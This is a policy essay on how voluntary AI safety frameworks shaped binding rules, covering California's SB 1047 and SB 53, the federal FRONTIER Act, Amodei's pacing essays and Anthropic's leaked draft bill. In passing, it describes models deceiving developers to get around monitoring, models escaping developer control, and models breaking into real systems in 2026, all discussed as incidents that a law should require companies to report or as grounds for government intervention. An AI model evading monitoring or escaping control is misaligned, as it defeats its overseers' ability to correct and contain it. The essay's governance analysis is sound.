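A law that makes a company follow its own framework is only as strict as the framework. Suppose one company promises to halt training if its model solves half of a named set of tasks before its security has passed a named audit. Another promises "appropriate" safeguards if its model gives attackers "significant" help. Both break their promises. The Attorney General could prove the case against the first company with a test score and a missing audit report. In the second case, the state would have to persuade a court of what "appropriate" and "significant" mean, while the company's experts argued otherwise.

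The company with the better framework therefore takes on more legal risk, which gives its lawyers a reason to suggest vaguer wording. The penalties are small, which weakens both this incentive and the incentive to comply.

The law also gives escape clauses legal standing. A company that loosens its safeguards because a rival has none is complying with its framework if the framework allows it. A company can also change its framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. The company therefore can't quietly drop a promise for good, but it can make the change weeks before explaining it. Anthropic's policy is stricter and requires the company to publish a new version before it takes effect.

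SB 53 fixes some problems that voluntary policies could not. Large developers in California must now at least describe how they define and assess their capability thresholds, which some published frameworks lacked. Employees who work on safety risks can report violations to the Attorney General, and their employers may not punish them for it. Companies must also describe and justify any redactions as far as they can without revealing what they redacted.

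The duty to comply could matter most when a company fails by accident, as Anthropic did when its classifiers were off on its contractors' platforms. The good-faith exception would probably protect a company that wrongly told the public such a safeguard was in place. But the exception covers only a company's statements, so failing to provide a safeguard that its framework promises could still be a violation. That gives companies a reason to check that their safeguards are switched on, but also another reason to promise less.

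Reporting is a weaker part of the law. Stolen weights or a loss of control count as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and the developer wasn't deliberately testing for it. The break-ins that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 were among the year's most useful warnings about how models behave, but most would probably not have qualified. Nobody was hurt, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own cases.

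California has done more to give companies' vague promises legal force than to make them precise. The EU's code does more to fix the vagueness, because it requires measurable risk tiers and has companies submit their frameworks to a regulator that can question them. But each company still has to define "acceptable" risk for itself.

### Has the weak version stuck?

Hubinger was right that there would be further chances to legislate. California passed SB 53 a year after Newsom vetoed the earlier bill, New York acted within months, and by July 2026 Congress had a bill to consider, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong commentary, explains what the bill would add to the state laws. Developers would need a published framework and a yearly independent audit once they had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. Because the bill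 counts spending as well as revenue, a rich company with few sales would find it harder to avoid these requirements. The largest developers, roughly five companies, would also have to retain a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously.

The bill would restore the kind of audit California removed, which is evidence against a permanent lock-in. But it is only a bill, and the commentary describes it as "still a visibility bill at heart". Lawmakers keep returning to the subject, and they keep starting from the company's own framework. Campos may therefore have been wrong that a weak law would prevent later ones, but right that it would shape them.

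California's law also provides only a limited process for improving it. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers the law covers. The department has no similar duty to recommend limits on risk or minimum safeguards. Legislators did write that additional legislation might be needed for smaller developers, so they expected to return to the law, but mainly to widen it.

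It is too early to settle the dispute between Campos and Hubinger, since the oldest of these laws is barely two years old. The early-wins theory predicts that the next law will be stronger, and the federal bill fits that prediction. But models became far more capable in 2026 and broke into real systems, which could have pushed politicians towards stronger rules even if no company had published a framework.

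### Amodei's essays on pacing

By 2026, Anthropic itself was arguing that laws like California's did not go far enough. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that safety advocates, including his company, had concentrated on transparency laws and similar steps because these felt like all that was possible, but that they "are not enough".

Anthropic published a framework for federal law with Dario Amodei's essay. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require developers to publish a safety framework and an account of each model's risks. It also proposes regular risk reports and independent evaluation. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating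 and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient one, and the government could block risky models.

Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports in February and four months later asked Congress to require them from everyone. This is how the testbed was supposed to work, but the company itself was proposing the law, and Congress had not passed it.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He was convinced partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry control the pace together, and that the United States seek cooperation on safety with China while keeping its chip export controls.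 Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators.

According to Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and noted that Amodei ran the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. His objection applies to pilots in general, because a company that tests a rule on itself also has the first chance to decide what the rule should be.

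In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei explains more fully how voluntary steps are supposed to spread, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is a plausible way to spread measures that recruits notice and companies can afford. It is less likely to persuade a rival to give up its lead, and Amodei now wants a law to control the pace.

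His outline has five principles and would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. In the newsletter commentary *AI*, Parekh (2026) summarises what each principle would involve.

| Amodei's principle | Earlier company policies | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use | Companies chose when to assess | Summary at release, and confidential summaries about internal use |
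| Government or licensed testers can block both release and internal training | Companies judged their own results | No power to block |
| Outside evaluators work inside the company, much as bank supervisors do | Occasional outside testing or review | No requirement |
| Companies wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one | None | None |
| Capability thresholds block training or deployment unless safety and security have improved to match | The central idea, but companies could waive or rewrite the thresholds | Companies describe their own thresholds |

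The last principle is essentially the 2023 RSP with government enforcement, so rivals would have to stop at the same point. The power to block training goes well beyond the state laws and most company policies, because a tester outside the company could stop a model before anyone had used it.

The new waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance, and to give people time to study a model before it helps create its successor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interpreted the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends as a sign of the pressure to keep up with rivals. The gap also limits what lawmakers can learn from the pilot, because a two-week delay won't show the drawbacks of a three-month one. Constantin (2026),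 in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might get longer.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. Karnofsky had hoped for something similar when he helped develop RSPs, with voluntary practice as the floor. Amodei still considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable, and his thresholds would be conditional, like those in an RSP.

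Those thresholds would also have to be precise enough for a regulator to enforce. Even Anthropic, which has had more practice writing them than any other company, has rewritten its threshold for automated research twice since February.

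## Did voluntary policies delay or weaken binding rules?

Voluntary policies could prevent or weaken regulation in two ways. Lawmakers and voters might see that companies have published safety rules, assume that the problem is under control, and lose interest in passing a law. Or companies might cite their policies when lobbying to argue that a bill is unnecessary or should require less.

These two effects would leave different evidence. If the policies made people relax, support for a law should fall after companies publish them, and officials who oppose a bill should say that companies are already managing the danger. If companies used the policies for lobbying, their letters should mention the policies, and bills should move towards what the companies requested. Lobbying could work even if lawmakers didn't believe that the companies were safe, because they might just want a respectable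 reason to give way.

### Experiments on environmental rules

The best evidence that voluntary policies reduce demand for regulation comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz ran experiments in which they told voters, activists and government officials about companies' voluntary programmes to limit their own environmental damage. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. In an article for Stanford GSB (2019), Malhotra explains that a company might do more than the law requires to signal to citizens, activists and politicians that a burdensome new law isn't worth the effort.

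The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. In the 2017 version of the paper, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz reported the effect only when nearly all companies did. AI companies have never come close to that level of participation, since several that promised frameworks at Seoul did not publish them. Their policies should therefore reassure people less than an industry-wide programme would, and California's legislature cited the gaps as a reason to pass SB 53. But legislators don't always know which companies aren't taking part, and a trade group has little reason to tell them.

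Voluntary action by companies can also increase public support for binding rules. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) reports two studies of how people respond when companies adopt politically contested practices, a category that includes cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry. News of the change could increase support for a law requiring it, though the effect depended on people's politics.

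The two results may be compatible, because Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what companies had already adopted, whereas Malhotra and colleagues asked about much stricter ones. A voluntary policy may therefore help a law that copies it but hurt one that goes further. That would fit the record on AI, since California and New York now require large developers to publish a framework but not to pause.

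Economic theory is also mixed. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a contest between companies, activists and a regulator. When companies can regulate themselves, society saves on administrative costs but waits longer for a resolution. If there is no active regulator, companies restrain themselves to prevent or end boycotts, which benefits activists and hurts companies. The United States had no regulator for frontier AI in 2023, so this part of the model favours the defenders of RSPs, although AI companies were not facing much of a boycott.

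The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows what can go wrong if lawmakers relax. American chemical companies adopted it in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The programme had no real penalties for members that ignored it. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical companies and found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly. A legislator who took membership as a sign of progress would have been wrong, though the study doesn't show that the programme prevented any law.

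Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on AI safety frameworks. The environmental results may not transfer well. Malhotra and colleagues used issues such as plastic packaging, which most voters can picture, but most voters have never heard of a capability threshold. This unfamiliarity could make a company's policy less reassuring, because few people know about it, or more reassuring, because few can judge its quality. Officials would be the most useful group to test. Researchers could tell some officials about the frameworks, tell others that several companies have none, and ask both groups which rules they would support.

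### Did lawmakers relax about AI?

Companies' voluntary policies did not stop California's legislators from pursuing binding rules. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks when the state Senate passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, by 32 votes to 1 in 2024. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee then called an amended version "a strong framework for effective oversight". Courthouse News reported that the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, considered the companies' commitments admirable but said such promises "rarely work out well for the public".

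In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), senators told OpenAI that the voluntary commitments it had made with the White House were an important step towards public trust, but they also gave the company until 13 August to answer questions about its safety.

These people all already cared about the subject. A legislator who read about the companies' promises and decided not to write a bill would leave no record, so nobody can rule out that some legislators did this.

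### The letters on SB 1047

There is much more evidence about lobbying. Under SB 1047, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow a safety and security protocol, which was much like an RSP. In the version before the legislature in July 2024, the protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. A new state agency would have issued guidance, and the state could have sued a company before any harm occurred.

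Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that month that it had applied its own policy to two major product launches and found it effective and not too burdensome. It made the testbed argument that a law could therefore reasonably require every large developer to have a similar policy. But it also drew on its experience to argue that the state "should not prescribe or enforce what is in" such a policy. The company's leaders had spent months on theirs, and the first launch under it still uncovered many ambiguities. Anthropic called such policies "wet clay" and warned that a state agency could easily lock in bad practices.

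The vagueness of the first RSP became an argument against a more precise law. In this case, vague limits contributed to weak regulation, though critics had usually treated the two as separate complaints.

Anthropic supported a law in addition to its own policy because, it wrote, private companies did not have adequate incentives to manage these risks. It wanted the state to punish companies for failing to publish or follow a protocol and for lying about it. Under its proposal, a developer whose poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic thought this would give companies a better incentive than detailed rules, but that depends on a company surviving the catastrophe and on the threat of a lawsuit influencing its decisions beforehand.

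The legislature accepted many of the changes, removing the proposed agency and greatly narrowing the state's power to sue before harm occurred. In August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's proposal, and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The company pointed out that the public could not check whether companies followed their voluntary plans, and that nothing stopped them from making misleading statements about those plans. It also doubted that Congress would act in time. It wrote that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. Amodei proposed some a little over two years later.

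OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models, partly for national security and partly to stay ahead of China. It listed the White House's voluntary commitments among the federal efforts already under way, but did not mention its own Preparedness Framework. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any of the bill's provisions, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

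Trade groups relied more on the White House commitments. In its *Floor Alert* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that many of its members had signed them because they preferred a national approach. An industry coalition made a similar argument in a letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047, published by CCIA (2024), a technology trade association. The coalition said it might support an executive order or another bill the following year, but "the solution is not SB 1047". Supporters of the bill argued that if companies had already promised to do most of what it required, they had little reason to object to a law that held them to it.

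Much of the opposition to the bill had nothing to do with voluntary policies. According to Local News Matters, Meta warned that the bill would deter innovation, and Google warned that it would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. The incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 start-up founders said in a letter that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, expressed fear that companies might leave the state or withhold models there.

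Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. He did not mention company safety policies or the White House commitments. He warned that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", which critics also said about RSPs. He also wrote that companies must adopt safety protocols and that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

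Companies and trade groups used voluntary commitments to argue against the bill in their letters, but the letters don't show that this persuaded Newsom. Except for Anthropic's, the letters mostly cited the White House commitments of July 2023 rather than the companies' own frameworks, so RSPs in the strict sense played a smaller part.

Amodei thinks the result was nearly inevitable. In a December 2026 post on X, reprinted in full in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), he wrote that the bill had almost no chance unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and that all of them loathed it. Anthropic did not yet count as large. He said he spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks and tried to get the other companies to soften their opposition, but they found even the amended version too strict. He also called Newsom to repeat Anthropic's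 support.

### Anthropic's 2024 proposal and SB 53

SB 53, the law California passed a year later, looks a lot like Anthropic's July 2024 proposal.

| What Anthropic asked for in July 2024 | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Developers must publish a safety plan, but choose its contents | The same |
| The state punishes developers for not following the plan or for making false statements about it | The same, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
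| No new agency to set safety standards | Creates none; developers report to the existing Office of Emergency Services |
| 15 days to report a safety incident, instead of 72 hours | Normally 15 days |
| A developer shares liability if a poor plan contributes to a catastrophe | Not included |

The last row matters because Anthropic had called liability the core of its proposal. In August 2024, it warned that transparency alone would let companies declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval. SB 53 also includes fines, but they are small for companies of this size. California adopted most of Anthropic's case for leaving companies alone, but not the liability that was supposed to make this safe.

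The resemblance doesn't prove that Anthropic caused the outcome. Newsom's expert group had also recommended transparency, and a legislature whose bill has just been vetoed will naturally try something milder. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but Amodei wrote in October 2026, as Mowshowitz records, that the company had argued for a stronger version and was "not the limiting factor". In his December post, he added that Anthropic had prepared a stronger draft early on, but the bill's author had to compromise until at least one other large AI company was neutral.

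Amodei describes all this as a search for the strongest bill that could pass. That is only partly consistent with the July 2024 letter, in which Anthropic argued that a narrower bill would win broader support, but also that detailed rules would be a mistake in themselves.

OpenAI is the clearest case of a company proposing voluntary agreements as a substitute for binding state law. In March 2025, in its proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, it suggested that companies voluntarily work with the federal government on security and get relief from state rules in return. In August, it asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California's SB 53 nevertheless requires every large developer to publish a framework and follow it.

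Amodei credits SB 53, California's law, with making stronger state bills possible. He says Anthropic later worked on stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and played a key role in Illinois, which passed the law he considers the strongest in the country. If so, SB 53's weakness did not stop other states from going further, though Congress could still override them.

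### National politics and competition with China

A different explanation for the lack of federal law is that Republicans in Washington did not want one. In 2025, supporters of federal pre-emption tried and failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws. A draft executive order leaked in November would have set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court, according to Duball's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*.

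*Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* quotes the draft order as saying that SB 53 rested on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk. The order also accused unnamed people of using fear to capture regulators. The government doubted that there was much risk. If RSPs had reassured it, it would have argued that companies were managing the risk.

Opponents of binding rules also cited competition with China, an argument OpenAI could still have made in 2024 if no company had ever published a framework. Congress was slow to regulate technology even in areas unrelated to RSPs, and by 2024 it had not passed a general data privacy law.

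Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026 changed federal attitudes to AI. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the White House, where officials had spent months dismissing the security risks and trying to override state safety laws. President Trump then signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Days later, a bipartisan group in the House released a 269-page draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its pre-emption was so broad that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

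Voluntary policies and political opposition to regulation can together forestall binding rules. Officials who don't want to regulate may find a voluntary scheme useful because it lets them say they have done something. Trump's order could be an example, though voluntary reviews might also give the government the experience it needs to make such reviews compulsory.

Amodei also blames some safety advocates. He says they pushed for too strong a bill in 2024 and made it too partisan on social media, which unintentionally strengthened a lasting coalition against regulation. He says Anthropic spent most of its political effort in 2025 and 2026 fighting that coalition, including several attempts at federal pre-emption. This theory is convenient for Anthropic, which had urged moderation, and the coalition might have formed anyway. But if he is right, demanding a much stronger law can also delay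 regulation.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft revived the charge that Anthropic was forestalling binding rules, although it had done more than any other company to support state laws. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that the company "found itself on the defensive".

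*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the draft bill, under which independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The evaluator would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend the model.

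Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill would have overridden California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It would have left state laws on child safety and civil rights in place. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have overridden largely the same state laws, but Anthropic's draft was also meant to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

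Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". It would have required the court to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, users and the public, but not the harm from leaving the model available. The court would also have decided every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. Since the draft would have removed state powers as well, Calvin thought it would probably be harder to get an order against a dangerous model than under existing law.

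Charlie Bullock, of the think tank LawAI, objected to the lack of licences or standards for evaluators, whom he expected to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, said that a bill overriding state safety laws should at least create federal rules that could change over time. Anthropic's draft never allowed the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for what counted as a safe model. Yet when it endorsed SB 53, the company had written that regulators should be able to update rules to keep up with the technology.

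Hashim found some parts of the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act, including those on company security, models escaping control, and automated AI research. But he thought that Congress was unusually ready to act after a summer of incidents, and that a weak law could use up the opportunity. Mowshowitz didn't think the draft was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law.

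Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that congressional offices had asked what the company's published framework would look like as a bill (reproduced in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He said the wording on pre-emption would change, and that states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He wanted courts to guard against abuse of the power to block models, but agreed that the bar for using that power could not be so high that the government never used it.

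When asked about the risk threshold, he said it came directly from California law. SB 53 uses those figures to define the catastrophes that companies must plan for and report on, but the draft bill used them to define what the government would have to show before it could stop a model. A number that is reasonable for disclosure can be much too high for an emergency power, since nobody would want to wait for a threat of 50 deaths before acting. This is the strongest support in the record for Campos's worry about weak early rules, because a compromise in a light state law became the starting point for a stronger federal power.

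In his December post, Amodei admitted that Anthropic should not have made the text look like a complete bill and that the pre-emption was too broad. He wrote that he had not read the text himself because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a law, and that he would have gone through every word twice if it had been. He denied that the company had given up on stronger rules and promised to judge state and federal bills by the ideas in his November essay.

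Anthropic's chief executive had not read a bill that would have overridden the country's main AI safety laws, which isn't very reassuring. His explanation makes a deliberate plot less likely, and the company retreated within days. But congressional offices already had the text, and if nobody had leaked it, they might have used it without the public knowing its source.

Amodei also defended the use of courts. In his experience, an agency that can block a model for any reason doesn't have to be rigorous and may end up approving more models, whereas one that has to justify its decisions in court is often stricter. That is a fair argument for making officials give reasons, but it doesn't follow that the government should have to win a case before a dangerous model goes offline. Mowshowitz would let officials block the model first and give the company a quick way to challenge the decision, which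 would also force officials to explain themselves.

### Who should write the rules?

Karpf had objected to Amodei's role a month before the leak. He thought Amodei probably meant what he wrote, but he also thought that all the proposals happened to benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them if they got in its way. Anthropic wanted the government to require tests and audits that the company had already adopted, which would put its rivals at a disadvantage. Dana and Nadler note that economists have described the same strategy in other industries, where a company may adopt costly standards in the hope that the law will then impose them on its competitors.

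Karpf was particularly doubtful about evaluators who work inside companies. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government sends them and can impose heavy fines. He argued that evaluators would depend on the AI companies if they were paid well, and would soon apply for jobs there if they were paid badly. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. Anthropic's draft bill did little to address his concern, since it let developers pay their evaluators.

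A company can benefit from a rule that is also good for the public, and Amodei's November proposals would give the government real power over Anthropic. Karpf's objection is stronger when applied to the legislative process. By Amodei's account, SB 1047 could not become law unless a large AI company was at least neutral, and SB 53 had to be weakened until one was. That gave companies something close to a veto, regardless of their published policies.

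Anthropic may have had similar influence in Washington. In October 2026, Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements with Anthropic had put a Senate agreement on advanced AI on hold. Anthropic may have wanted a stronger bill or a weaker one, but either way the three senators apparently found it hard to proceed without its agreement.

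### After the midterms

Federal legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, who followed Trump's lead, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Their leaders have called for an AI law, though the White House may resist it. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) judged that AI had not decided many races, but that strong legislation had become much more likely. Amodei's own proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

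If national politics was the main obstacle, a strong federal law should now be easier to pass, even with the companies' frameworks still in place. If Congress instead passes a law that overrides state laws and leaves companies to set their own limits, the charge that the frameworks forestalled binding rules will look stronger. Neither result would be conclusive, because Congress will be deciding under very different conditions from those of 2024. Models have since broken into real systems, Anthropic has dropped its pause commitment, and its chief executive now asks for binding limits.

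The EU passed a law with much larger fines while the same companies had the same policies, so RSPs don't stop a government that is determined to regulate. But the EU's code of practice also lets companies define acceptable risk, and the EU might have set its own limit on risk if companies had not already developed their own approach.

Without published RSPs, legislators might have had no working example for SB 1047's safety protocols, and produced a weaker bill or none. Or they might have written specific limits into the bill, and Anthropic could not have cited its own experience when asking them not to. Nobody can tell which would have happened. Company lobbying records could narrow the uncertainty, but Amodei says that most of Anthropic's work on these bills happened in private.
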